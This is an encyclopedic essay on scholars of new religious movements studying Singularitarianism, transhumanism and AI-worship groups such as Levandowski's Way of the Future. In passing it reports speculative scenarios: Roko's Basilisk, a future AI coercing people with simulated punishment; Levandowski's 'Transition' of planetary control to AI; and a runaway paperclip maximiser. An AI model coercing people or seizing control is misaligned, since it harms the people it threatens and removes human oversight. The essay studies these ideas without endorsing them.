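# The study of new religious movements applied to Singularitarianism and AI worship

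## What scholars of new religious movements study, and why they turned to AI

The study of new religious movements (NRMs) is a branch of the sociology, anthropology and history of religion that covers religious groups of recent origin outside the established traditions. These include the Unification Church, Scientology, the Hare Krishna movement and many small, lesser-known groups. Since the late 1990s, some of its scholars have also written about artificial intelligence. They study people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence and transform or save humanity, as well as small groups that revere AI as a god. The people who expect superintelligent machines mostly describe their outlook as scientific or philosophical, and some are outspoken atheists, so concepts developed to study groups like the Unification Church may not fit them.

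### From "cult" to "new religious movement"

"Cult" once meant worship. The Latin *cultus* was the care that people owed to a god or a temple, and historians still write of the cult of the saints. *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading* (Paradis, 2023) traces the word into sociology, where it became a technical term for a religious group looser than a church or sect, and then into popular speech, where it came to mean a small group that controls and harms its members. The death of more than 900 followers of Jim Jones at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978 did much to establish the popular meaning. In the following years, researchers studied why people join such groups and whether "brainwashing" explains it. The sociologist Eileen Barker (1986) reviewed this research in *Religious Movements*.

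By then many of her colleagues had dropped the word "cult", partly out of courtesy and partly for a logical reason. If a cult is by definition a group that brainwashes recruits and abuses children, nobody can find out whether a particular cult does these things, because the definition already assumes it does. In *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, Barker (2014) calls this confusing definition with discovery. She deliberately defines an NRM only as a religion most of whose members are first-generation converts. Several traits tend to follow. Converts are keener than people born into a faith, though they often leave as fast as they came. Many groups have a founder with sweeping personal authority, draw a hard line between "them" and "us", meet suspicion from outsiders, and change quickly. Barker offers these as things to look for, and warns that no activity is both typical of NRMs and absent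 from older religions.

The choice of word matters a good deal to the people described. Scientology fought the American tax authorities for recognition as a religion and won, which gained it tax privileges. Transcendental Meditation argued in court that it was a technique, not a religion, so that schools and prisons could teach it, but it lost. Paradis adds custody disputes and asylum claims in which a group's standing affects the outcome. In Erraticus' *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* (2018), the religion scholar Rebecca Moore observes that once a group is called a "cult", its teaching is called brainwashing and its community a compound.

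The dispute continues, with critics calling scholars such as Moore "cult apologists". Moore traces it to the different evidence each side sees. People in "cultic studies" tend to be psychologists, counsellors and social workers, who meet former members hurt by a group, while sociologists and historians look at whole memberships. A man abused by a priest will describe the Catholic Church differently than a full congregation will, and Moore's point is that both are reporting honestly. Clinicians can therefore assume that injured members are typical, while sociologists can overlook a few badly injured people when they average across a large group.

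Not everyone inside the movements likes the newer term, "NRM", either. A paper published by CESNUR, a research centre on new religions, notes that the Hare Krishna movement claims to be the world's oldest religion and that the Bahá'ís consider theirs an emergent world religion. Some members suspect the term is just a polite way of saying "cult".

### What makes something a religion

*The Concept of Religion*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two broad ways scholars define religion. Substantive definitions are based on what people believe in. For the Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor, the minimum was "belief in spiritual beings". Functional definitions are based on what a set of practices does. Émile Durkheim counted as religion any practices that unite people into a single moral community, while the theologian Paul Tillich counted any concern that organises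 a person's values.

Football supporters gather every week, wear their club's colours, sing together and bring up their children in what they may call the faith. They count as religious under Durkheim's definition but not under Tylor's, since they don't think the club is a spirit. A functional theory can even imply that supporters belong to a religion without knowing it, as Times Higher Education's *In theory, religion could go on and on* remarks. Conversely, a Thai villager who wears an amulet against forest spirits is religious for Tylor, but Durkheim would call this magic, and Tillich would call it an everyday precaution rather than an ultimate concern.

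Under a functional definition, religion is whatever gives people solidarity or direction, so every society will turn out to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this universality is a product of the definition, not a discovery. Likewise, the claim that a belief about AI "functions as a religion" may, taken alone, mean only that the belief gives people purpose and company, as football also can. Some scholars therefore require a religion to have a particular kind of content as well as a function. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz held that symbols and rituals with no reference to a metaphysical order are secular, however strongly people feel about them.

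NRM scholars have usually preferred a broad definition of religion. Barker follows Tillich and counts as religious whatever answers questions of ultimate concern, such as what happens at death. This definition lets her accept the Raelians' description of their movement as an atheistic religion. Raelians believe that extraterrestrials created humankind. Scholars had therefore accepted a religion with no god and a technological creation story before they took much interest in computers.

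A related idea is implicit religion, meaning commitments that function as religion in people's lives even though those people don't call them religious. Robert Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) uses Japan as an example. Ian Reader reported that Japanese acquaintances regularly assured him that Japanese religion no longer existed, though people there still hold annual rites for objects such as printing blocks. The concept is useful but a little dangerous, because it lets scholars overrule what people say about themselves. To apply it, they need evidence of what people do, beyond a resemblance between a group's story and a religious one.

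Methodological agnosticism is the practice of studying a belief without ruling on whether it is true. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, illustrates it in her account of Annie Besant (1847–1933), a British atheist and socialist who became president of the Theosophical Society. Besant believed that hidden Masters, most of them living in the Himalayas, were guiding human evolution, and that one of them had given her the task of winning Home Rule for India. Wessinger explains what this belief led Besant to do and how it sustained her faith in progress, without arguing about whether the Masters exist.

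Predictions with dates make this restraint somewhat harder to maintain. The American broadcaster Harold Camping announced Judgement Day for 21 May 2011, and by the next day anyone could see that it had not come. Scholars then ask what believers do next. In past cases, Barker notes, they have recalculated the date, decided that the event took place in the spirit world, or preached harder. Many claims about AI can also be checked. A scholar of religion who does not say whether these claims are true leaves that judgement to others, and the scholar's silence is not evidence for or against the claims.

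### Charisma and the millennium

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture given to students in Munich, the German sociologist Max Weber asked, "When and why do men obey?" He gave three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate. The first is tradition, as when a patriarch rules because patriarchs always have. The second is legal and rational, as when people obey a civil servant because they accept the rules that created the office and the competence of whoever fills it. The third is charisma, an "extraordinary and personal gift of grace", and its model is the prophet. Weber added that the pure types seldom occur in reality.

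Scholars of religion treat charisma as a relation between a bearer and those who believe, rather than as a personal quality, as in ordinary speech. Wessinger (2005) writes in *New Religious Movements* that if nobody believes a person's claim to revelation, that person has no charisma. In 1909 Besant's colleague Charles Leadbeater picked out a thirteen-year-old boy, Jiddu Krishnamurti, as the future vehicle of a messianic World Teacher. Twenty years later, with Besant present, Krishnamurti dissolved the order that had formed to await the Teacher and said that he wanted no new religion. Besant went on believing in him until she died, so a person can have charisma without wanting it. On this account, the bearer need not even be human, provided that people believe.

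New groups rely on charisma because they cannot point to centuries of custom and seldom have many members. In AI and Faith's *Interview with Beth Singler, Cambridge-based researcher on AI and Religion*, Singler, an anthropologist, notes that some accounts base religious legitimacy on age or membership, while others leave room for new charismatic authorities or "rationalities". These "rationalities" matter when a group claims to follow reason itself, though that is not quite what Weber meant by rational authority, which rests on rules and offices. A brilliant adviser who answers to no rule is closer to Weber's charismatic prophet.

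Millennialism takes its name from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. The historian Norman Cohn, who studied medieval revolutionaries, defined it as the expectation of a salvation that is collective, earthly, imminent, total and brought about by supernatural agencies. Wessinger broadened this definition after studying newer groups. She defines millennialism as belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation, earthly or heavenly, that removes the unpleasant limits of the human condition. In her definition, a divine or superhuman agent brings this about, alone or with human help. She changed "supernatural" to "superhuman" in response to UFO religions, whose members expect rescue by advanced beings acting within natural law, but the broader term can also include a machine.

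Wessinger divides millennialism into two types. Catastrophic millennialists, such as the Branch Davidians, who saw their leader David Koresh as the messiah of the last days, think the present world is so corrupt that it must be destroyed before the new one can come. Progressive millennialists believe, as Besant did, that the world is improving and that people can finish the work by following a higher plan. Progressive millennialism can still be fast and violent. Wessinger classes Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which some thirty million people starved, as revolutionary progressive millennialism. Believers also move between the two types. The Holy Order of MANS began among Californian hippies with hopes of a New Age, but its outlook grew more catastrophic as it met opposition.

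Wessinger calls one variant avertive apocalypticism, in which a prophet foretells destruction but teaches that people can still prevent it. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Clare Prophet of the Church Universal and Triumphant told her followers that spoken "decrees" to the ascended masters could hold off nuclear war.

### The Singularity, and four attitudes to it

The Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, Susannah Crockford's entry in CDAMM's critical dictionary of apocalyptic movements, gives the term's history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In the 1960s I. J. Good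 described how this could happen through an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous and put the Singularity at about 2045.

Singularitarianism is the belief that the Singularity is coming and that people should act to bring it about or make it go well. Transhumanism is a broader and older movement to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. A transhumanist may care about gene editing or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) but have no opinion about superintelligence.

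Expecting superintelligence, hoping for salvation through it and worshipping an AI are logically separate attitudes, though writers on this subject often conflate them. The first is a forecast, which a person can hold with delight, dread or indifference. The second adds a promise. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expect people to copy their minds into machines and live indefinitely, which fits Wessinger's words about removing the limits of the human condition almost exactly. Worship means revering a present or future AI, as the engineer Anthony Levandowski proposed with his church, Way of the Future. Most people who hope to upload their minds don't worship anything, and someone can pray to a chatbot without having any view about the Singularity.

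AI-risk concern is the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. People can hold this view without being confident that superintelligence is near, as long as they judge the chance of catastrophe too large to ignore. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom CDAMM describes as rejecting singularity predictions, illustrates the worry with a machine that is told to make paperclips but given no sensible limit. The machine turns everything within reach into paperclips, without malice, and nobody is saved.

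Crockford openly uses "technological millenarianism" in a loose sense that covers both the golden age and the destruction of the human race. Wessinger's stricter definition requires salvation, so it excludes the expectation of plain extinction. A writer who calls both Kurzweil and Bostrom millenarian may therefore mean something different in each case. The attitudes do mix in practice, and the same person may expect superintelligence, hope it will cure ageing, and fear that it will kill everyone first.

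### How the research began

The approach has roots in the study of millennialism. A 1997 collection on contemporary apocalyptic movements included Wessinger's proposal of progressive and catastrophic types of millennialism. It also included a chapter by John Bozeman on technological millenarianism in the United States, which covered eugenics, cryonics and the Singularity. In 2000 the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich published work on the religious side of research into AI and artificial life.

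William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of new religions, held that religion gives people psychological compensation for things they cannot have. He predicted that science and technology would in time supply the real rewards and religion would fade, so his theory was also an argument for replacing religion. He also worked toward that future. As Geraci recounts, Bainbridge was a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, co-edited government-sponsored volumes on technologies to enhance human performance, and helped to found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a transhumanist group that aimed at mind uploading. He knew the movement from within, as few sociologists could, but he was not a methodological agnostic about it, and Geraci treats him as part of the evidence.

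Amarnath Amarasingam examined futurology as a new religious movement in a 2008 article. The same year, Geraci gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to popular books, chiefly Moravec's and Kurzweil's, that he read as repeating the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought.

Beth Singler came to AI after doctoral research on the Indigo Children, an ethnography of the New Age idea that certain children and adults are a new step in human evolution, expressed in language that is half spiritual and half scientific. She had also studied Jediism, which some people entered as their religion on British census forms as a joke and which gained some legitimacy as others repeated it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (Singler and Cotter, 2020), she describes finding similar communities around AI, made up of scattered people who meet online and call their groups churches or, in some cases,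 "un-religions". She acknowledges that a sceptic could say these are not really religions, then asks, "But who gets to decide that?"

Singler thinks the subject deserves study because AI will disrupt societies and so their religions, may give rise to new movements, and reopens old questions about what a person is. Scientists have objected that she draws on conversations with "like five people". She concedes that she does not do big data and says she looks for moments when religion and AI clearly mix. Such moments can show that some people talk this way, but not how common it is. Her textbook on religion and AI has a chapter on NRMs. According to Lemasters's (2024) review, *Beth Singler Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, the book places AI groups in a familiar sequence: the public first fears a new religion, then reduces it to a stereotype, and finally mocks it.

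## The case for and against calling Singularitarianism a religious movement

Most arguments for treating Singularitarianism as religious start from Robert Geraci's comparison of popular AI books with the apocalypses of ancient Judaism and Christianity. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) argues that both groups of ancient believers felt alienated from the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies to live in there. He finds a technological counterpart for each of these in the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

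### Ancient apocalypses and modern robots

4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation predict that God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and set up a perfect kingdom. In these texts, sin has tainted human bodies, so the saved will need glorified, angelic ones to enter the kingdom, and God has fixed all of this in advance.

Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), treat the body as the source of misery, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think before they die. For Moravec, the worst thing about a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Geraci reads this view as a form of alienation, in which the mind has all the value and the body holds it back.

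The new world is cyberspace, where, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". People would get there by mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person as software. Software can be copied any number of times, so an uploaded person need never die. Both authors think that a person is a pattern rather than a particular body, so a good enough simulation of a dead person would be that person. Geraci sees this as the resurrection of the dead. The machines would eventually spread through space and turn "dumb" matter into thinking matter, until the universe itself became conscious.

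In Singularitarianism, evolution takes the place of God's plan. Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns holds that orderly systems, including human culture, progress exponentially. He treats Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as an instance of it.

The parallel is closest in Kurzweil, who calls his work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. Others on Geraci's list fit less well. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies, so the third element is missing. Ancient salvation also depended on a person's behaviour, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil describe no last judgement and no wicked party to defeat, except perhaps ageing. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity, but he thinks the line of descent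 is clear in hindsight. However, the wish not to die is common enough that the two groups could have developed similar ideas independently.

Geraci compares the West with Japan. If Western hopes for robots come partly from Christianity, people in a country with other religions should hope for something else. In Shinto, sacred power (*kami*) can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects as well as in gods. When Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebration of Emperor Hirohito's accession in 1928, some people offered prayers to it. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests often performed rituals when a factory installed its robots, and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, though he said nobody can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. In all these cases the robot becomes part of the existing world,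 and people don't leave their bodies for a better world.

This is what we would expect from Geraci's account. But the two cultures being compared differ in many other ways, and Geraci says that nobody yet knows how the religions of India, for instance, might affect robotics there.

### Readers and believers

Geraci also tried to show that these ideas had spread. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. However, he recruited through robots.net and similar places, so the respondents were hobbyists who chose to answer, and people can read Kurzweil without agreeing with him. Geraci also cited interest in Singularity University, which Kurzweil and others had recently founded at a NASA research park in California with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. The programme used Kurzweil's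 books as textbooks, but it also taught medicine, law and finance, and some applicants might have been more interested in professional contacts than in immortality.

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers with a circulation above 385,000, ran a special report on the Singularity. Most contributors thought the event was far off or impossible, but Geraci counts the report as evidence of influence because the editors considered the subject worth debating. This seems generous, since by the same reasoning a hostile newspaper series on Scientology would be a sign of Scientology's success. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before.

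The organised movement was much smaller than the readership. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, put it at about 5,000 people worldwide.

### From religious ideas to a religion

A book can borrow a religious plot without its readers forming a religion, so Geraci connects the two with a definition from the historian of religions David Chidester, for whom religion is "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups fit this definition because they constantly discuss what people should become and which limits they should leave behind. Geraci also applies Chidester's term "authentic fake", meaning a fraudulent set of practices that still serves real religious functions by giving people community, purpose and a sense of transcendence. The term describes an effect on followers, but the word "fraudulent"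 also judges the practices, which fits poorly with the methodological agnosticism that scholars of new religions usually profess.

Amarnath Amarasingam argued more specifically in 2008 that futurology is an NRM. He pointed to its charismatic leaders, authoritative texts, air of mystery and fairly complete vision of salvation. He also used rational choice theory, which treats religions as firms that compete for customers by offering rewards such as eternal life. He assumed for the sake of argument that the futurologists' predictions would come true, in which case a movement that could abolish death would be a serious competitor to churches that promise an afterlife.

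The market argument is sound but limited, because it would apply equally to any technology that delivered what people had prayed for. An effective malaria drug competes with a healing shrine, but that doesn't make the drug's manufacturer a religion. Whether the movement has charismatic leaders is a better test. Kurzweil has admirers and many readers, but charisma in Weber's sense also requires people to accept a leader's authority, and buying a book is weak evidence that they do.

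Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Judaism, calls transhumanism a "secularist faith" because it takes over religious themes and goals in secular form and gives technology religious significance. One of its founders, the biologist Julian Huxley, who named it in 1957, similarly described his evolutionary humanism as a "religion without revelation". Tirosh-Samuelson also calls transhumanism a new religious movement, which is a stronger claim because a movement needs members who act together, while a faith can consist of ideas alone. Her purpose is partly critical, and in later work she argues that transhumanists contradict themselves by obsessing over the body while valuing only the mind.

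Beth Singler's case for implicit religion at least includes some behaviour. In 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI. Roko imagined a future superintelligence that would do so much good that every day of delay in building it would mean more deaths. It might then have a reason to punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help build it, because the threat of punishment would push them to help now. It could punish even the dead, by simulating them. People who had never heard the argument would be safe, because a threat cannot move someone who doesn't know about it. Reading the post therefore seemed to put the reader in danger, and the idea became known as Roko's Basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with its stare.

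The Last Word on Nothing, a science blog, compares Roko's Basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because an unbeliever who is wrong goes to hell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned discussion of the Basilisk. In *dont read this post*, Singler (2016) quotes the notice, which stated that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Her later article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, considers the argument's debt to older religious reasoning, the community's reaction, and the expectation that the Singularity will be a being with a will of its own. She finds it interesting that an explicitly secular community should adopt religious categories. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein makes a broader comparison, finding beliefs and rituals that resemble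 religion, including threats of damnation, in the technology industry's preoccupation with AI.

The fear and the ban are evidence of how people behaved, so they make a stronger case than a similarity between two stories. But moderators of ordinary forums also remove material that distresses readers, and the person who imposed the ban hoped that the argument was false. According to Wikipedia's article on *Roko's basilisk*, later writers dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential. It would also be odd for a religion, even an implicit one, to centre on a doctrine that its founder forbids people to discuss.

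Horváth and Lovász (2026) complain that scholars have studied transhumanism's doctrines and functions but have hardly asked what transhumanists experience. They turn to the American philosopher William James, who in 1902 defined religion as the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals in relation to whatever they consider divine. In his account, mystical experiences are brief, hard to put into words and seem to reveal a truth, and the person having one feels passive. James judged these experiences by their effects on a person's life and not by their causes, and he took his own experiments with nitrous oxide seriously. On this view, a virtual reality session that left someone kinder or less afraid of death could count as religious.

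One of Horváth and Lovász's examples is a member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association who needed urgent treatment during a difficult birth. She recalled her gratitude to the machines that had given life to her and her son, and her fondness for their humming. But she already belonged to a religious group, and many secular patients also feel grateful to medical machines. Her case makes it plausible that a transhumanist can have a religious experience of technology, but it doesn't show that transhumanism produces such experiences in people who weren't already religious. Horváth and Lovász conclude only that transhumanism can function as a religion insofar as it gives rise to such experiences, and they call for fieldwork to find out whether it does.

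### What Singularitarians say about themselves

Singularitarians have disputed the religious label for as long as critics have applied it. The pseudonymous Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calls the Singularity "the opposite of religion" because it rests on confidence in human skill and makes gods unnecessary. On this account, critics conclude that religion and technology are the same because both promise a better world, which is like concluding that a car is a cheetah because both are fast.

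The cheetah example defeats any argument from a single resemblance. Geraci relies on several resemblances that occur together, which are harder to dismiss, though he chose them after reading both sets of texts. Singularity Utopia's own circle also provides some awkward evidence. Singularity Utopia wrote for a website called Singularity-2045, and a Facebook group with almost the same name asked members to send "singularity messages" to friends or strangers by 20:45 on the first day of every month. This looks much like missionary work on a fixed schedule. But it was only one Facebook group, and other Singularitarians found such things embarrassing.

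Gordon Worley, who edited the early introductory guide *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, defines a Singularitarian as someone who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", which excludes people who merely expect it. He says the movement's elite are ideas, not people such as Yudkowsky, and that members have little use for the word "belief" because they attach little emotion to what they think. He also says that anyone who finds a hole in the argument should point it out. He doesn't want to convert the public, only to recruit people who can help, preferably by writing code.

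If Worley describes his friends accurately, they had no charismatic leader, worship or duty to believe. Other parts of his text support the people he is answering. He considers the Singularity inevitable and expects "general enlightenment", an end to suffering, and life for as long as anyone wants it. He thinks it may even lead to "Apotheosis", or elevation to divinity. These beliefs are progressive millennialism by Wessinger's definition, whatever their adherents call them. Worley adds that most Singularitarians think that if the Singularity has not happened by 2030, a disaster has probably prevented it. They therefore already have an explanation if the date passes, unlike Harold Camping's followers.

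Worley also mentions the "Sysop", short for system operator, a hypothetical superintelligence that would run the world roughly as an administrator runs a computer network and would stop its inhabitants from harming one another. An all-powerful protector invites comparison with God, so Singularitarians had to explain why it was something else. *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, a 2002 message to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, answers a critic who had called the Sysop a "deity" and absolute control intrinsically evil. The writer asks whether the laws of physics are intrinsically evil too, since nobody can break them either, and adds that the Sysop was one speculation, which people kept confusing with the basic principles of designing a friendly AI.

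The comparison with physics is a partial answer to the charge. People live under gravity without praying to it, and they might live under a Sysop that only enforced fixed rules in the same way. But the writer also expects a friendly AI to weigh the critic's moral argument, which gravity cannot do. A being that is all-powerful, listens to arguments and decides what is good has several of the attributes of a god. It lacks others, because people would have built it, it would not have created the universe, and nobody would owe it worship.

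When John Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious in any way, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky replied "No" and said that humanity should treat religion as a mistake and simply say "Oops". Cannon (2011), a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, agrees in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* that the Singularity in itself is not a religion, although he thinks the idea is compatible with religious views. He would welcome the religious label for his own association, so he has little reason to withhold it from the Singularity out of embarrassment.

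### Definitions that admit too much, and strands that differ

Self-description cannot settle the matter, since many undoubtedly religious movements also say they are not religions. The objection that the definitions are too wide is harder to answer. In *superlative summary* (2007), a blog exchange about futurism, a defender grants that Singularitarians share some motives with religious people but says the same is true of socialists, environmentalists and animal welfare campaigners. People also take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons. Chidester's definition is especially vulnerable to this objection. A primatologist who asks what separates people from chimpanzees is negotiating what it means to be human in relation to other creatures, and so is a sports official who decides which drugs athletes may use.

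People use religious vocabulary just as loosely. For *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) collected 181 tweets containing that phrase, posted over about five years. One described a Lyft driver who credited a good day to the algorithm that assigns rides. Some users were joking, some were using a metaphor, and some may have meant it, and Singler notes that readers shift between these interpretations. She also warns against assuming that AI simply fills a space left by God. That view depends on modern societies having lost their religion, which many scholars dispute, and it reduces religion to the answer to a need.

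A similar dispute divides historians of the idea of progress. Karl Löwith argued that modern belief in progress is the Christian history of salvation in secular form. Hans Blumenberg objected that this treats every secular hope as derived from theology, and held that the idea of progress had its own origins. Neither account neatly fits the record in Britain and America. Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist and minister, thought of scientific progress as part of God's programme, so his belief in progress was itself religious.

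The people scholars call transhumanist also come from at least two traditions. One developed in California from the 1960s around life extension, cryonics and self-improvement, and led to the Extropians and, in 1998, the World Transhumanist Association. The other consists of Moravec, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Frank Tipler, who from the mid-1980s wrote about machines replacing humanity. These four did not mention the transhumanist movement until the early 2000s.

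Religious influence is much easier to document in the second tradition. Tipler openly took his "Omega Point", a final state of the universe that he identifies with God, from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Kurzweil's stages of evolution, from matter through life and mind to a universe that wakes up, closely follow Teilhard's, though Kurzweil doesn't credit him. This is stronger evidence of descent than a likeness to the Book of Revelation, because the texts were written a short time apart and put the stages in the same order. The evidence doesn't apply to someone who takes supplements and hopes to live to 120. Tirosh-Samuelson draws a similar distinction. She calls the strand concerned with enhancing people now "straightforwardly secular" and finds the apocalyptic mentality in the strand that looks forward to immortality in cyberspace, but she still describes the whole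 movement as a faith.

Some transhumanists themselves object to religious thinking within transhumanism. Max More, who led the Extropians, condemned mixing technological utopia with Christian apocalypse, and Nick Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" partly for this reason. A scholar who calls all transhumanists religious has to explain why they put so much effort into criticising one another for being religious.

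### Probably not an organised movement

Mercer and Trothen, in *"New" New Religious Movements* (2026), go through the features one at a time and conclude more cautiously that transhumanism is a kind of faith but "probably does not, at least at present" qualify as an organised NRM. Calvin Mercer is a professor of religion who advises the Christian Transhumanist Association, and Tracy Trothen is an ethicist and ordained minister. They are summarising a book, tentatively titled *Transhumanism and Faith*, that is under contract with Cambridge University Press and does not appear to have come out yet.

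| NRM-like features they find | Features of many classic NRMs that they find missing |
|---|---|
| A shared ideology of transcendence through technology | Opposition to mainstream science |
| Stories about human destiny and salvation | Communes or hierarchical sects |
| Influential thinkers and "prophets" | Centralised charismatic authority |
| Quasi-sacred texts, manifestos and doctrinal FAQs | Separation from the surrounding society |
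| Communities and practices that some members treat as ritual or devotion | Strict boundaries between members and outsiders |

The left-hand column consists mostly of ideas and writings, and the right-hand one mostly of organisation. This partly explains why earlier scholars who worked from books found a religion, while those who looked for an institution did not. Mercer and Trothen also count several smaller groups as arguably NRMs in their own right, including the Church of Perpetual Life, the Turing Church and, without separate argument, Singularitarianism. Including Singularitarianism is hard to reconcile with Worley's claim that the movement's elite are ideas and not people. Mercer and Trothen reply that online groups are changing what an NRM looks like, and that newer ones can do without a main leader or a fixed place. They may be right, but each feature they make optional makes it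 easier for a group to qualify.

They sketch five possible futures. Some transhumanists may come to hold their technologies sacred and form identifiable NRMs, with doctrines and rituals, as the Church of Perpetual Life has begun to do. Existing religions may absorb transhumanist ideas, much as Mormon and Christian transhumanists already connect life extension with resurrection. A vaguer faith in technology may spread among people who would never call it religious. Enhanced humans, or AI systems themselves, may found new religions. They think the fifth possibility, some combination of the other four, is likely. They say they are not trying to predict which will prevail, and the list is so broad that almost any outcome would seem to fit it.

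## Groups that worship AI or expect an AI god

Most Singularitarians reject the word "religion", but Anthony Levandowski registered his organisation, Way of the Future, as a church. He filed papers for the nonprofit in 2015, while he was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars, and it became the best-known attempt to found a religion around AI. He announced plans for nearly everything that scholars look for in an NRM, but very little of it seems to have happened.

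### Way of the Future

Wired magazine broke the story of the group's 2015 filing in September 2017. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* quotes the filing as saying that the group would promote "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and improve society by understanding and worshipping it. "Realization" could mean discovering a god that already exists or building one. The papers that Levandowski sent to the American tax authorities are clearer, describing a Godhead "developed through computer hardware and software", according to *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (Epstein and Axios, 2021).

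Levandowski told Wired that "what is going to be created will effectively be a god". He asked what else anyone would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he didn't mean a god who makes lightning or hurricanes. In an interview for Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, Beth Singler compares this to the Turing test, which measures whether a machine's conversation passes for a person's. Levandowski similarly judges divinity by what a thing can do. Singler adds that religious believers would find this ridiculous, since nobody can define a god into being.

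Levandowski also had a practical motive. Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) summarises his account of "the Transition", his name for the Singularity, in which control of the planet passes from humans to something cleverer. He wanted this to happen peacefully, and he wanted the new ruler to know who had helped it. "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" he asked. He also compared the work to raising a gifted child, with his followers as the parents.

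This idea is a milder version of Roko's Basilisk, since both give people a reason to help the machine before it exists. It fits Wessinger's definition of millennialism less well. Although the Transition is collective and a superhuman agent is in charge, life as a well-treated pet doesn't remove many of the limits of the human condition.

When Wired first reported on the church, Levandowski was already in a legal fight with Google over trade secrets. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020, but Donald Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. State and federal records cited by Axios show that the church was dissolved at the end of 2020, though many accounts say 2021 because the news came out that February. Graziosi (2021), in *Alexander Levandowski* (the headline has his first name wrong), reports that Levandowski gave the church's $175,172 to the legal defence fund of the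 NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. He chose it because of the summer 2020 George Floyd protests. He did not explain why he closed the church, but indicated that he had been considering it for some time. The church's balance had not changed since 2017, so followers do not seem to have donated during that time.

In November 2023 Levandowski announced a revival of his church. He told Bloomberg that a "couple thousand people" were joining him, a figure that Epstein and others repeated. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) describes the new church as a "mechanism" for people to understand AI and shape the public discussion of it. Gizmodo found this less mystical than the original plan, but Levandowski still spoke of things that could see everything, be everywhere and perhaps guide people as God would.

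Later sources disagree about whether the revival happened. *If Not a Religion, Then What?*, a paper on how states should treat AI-based religions, refers only to a "potential revival". Ritter, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 profile of Singler published by her own university, reports that the group "has since disbanded". The original corporation no longer exists. Levandowski announced a second version, but none of these accounts describes a meeting, a member other than him, or any church activity since the announcement. The church is probably inactive, though Levandowski may consider it open.

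### What the church had and what it only planned

The usual markers of a new religious movement help distinguish what Levandowski's church planned from what it did. Some of the evidence comes from hostile Christian commentators, but Patheos summarised Levandowski's own interview, and The Christian Post's *False religion rising with robot messiah* quoted Wired's report on the filings.

| Marker | What Levandowski announced | What the evidence supports |
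|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | AI will become a god and take charge of the planet | Well documented in filings, interviews and a website |
| Founder's authority | A "Dean" who appoints the board of directors | Documented on paper, but with no account of followers who obeyed him |
| Texts | A scripture called "The Manual" | Still being written in 2017 |
| Ritual | Liturgies and places of worship | No building and no apparent ceremonies |
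| Community | Outreach to AI professionals first, with workshops around San Francisco | No apparent regular meetings; the only membership figure is the founder's |
| Boundaries | The god may favour people who helped it | No known rule about who belonged |

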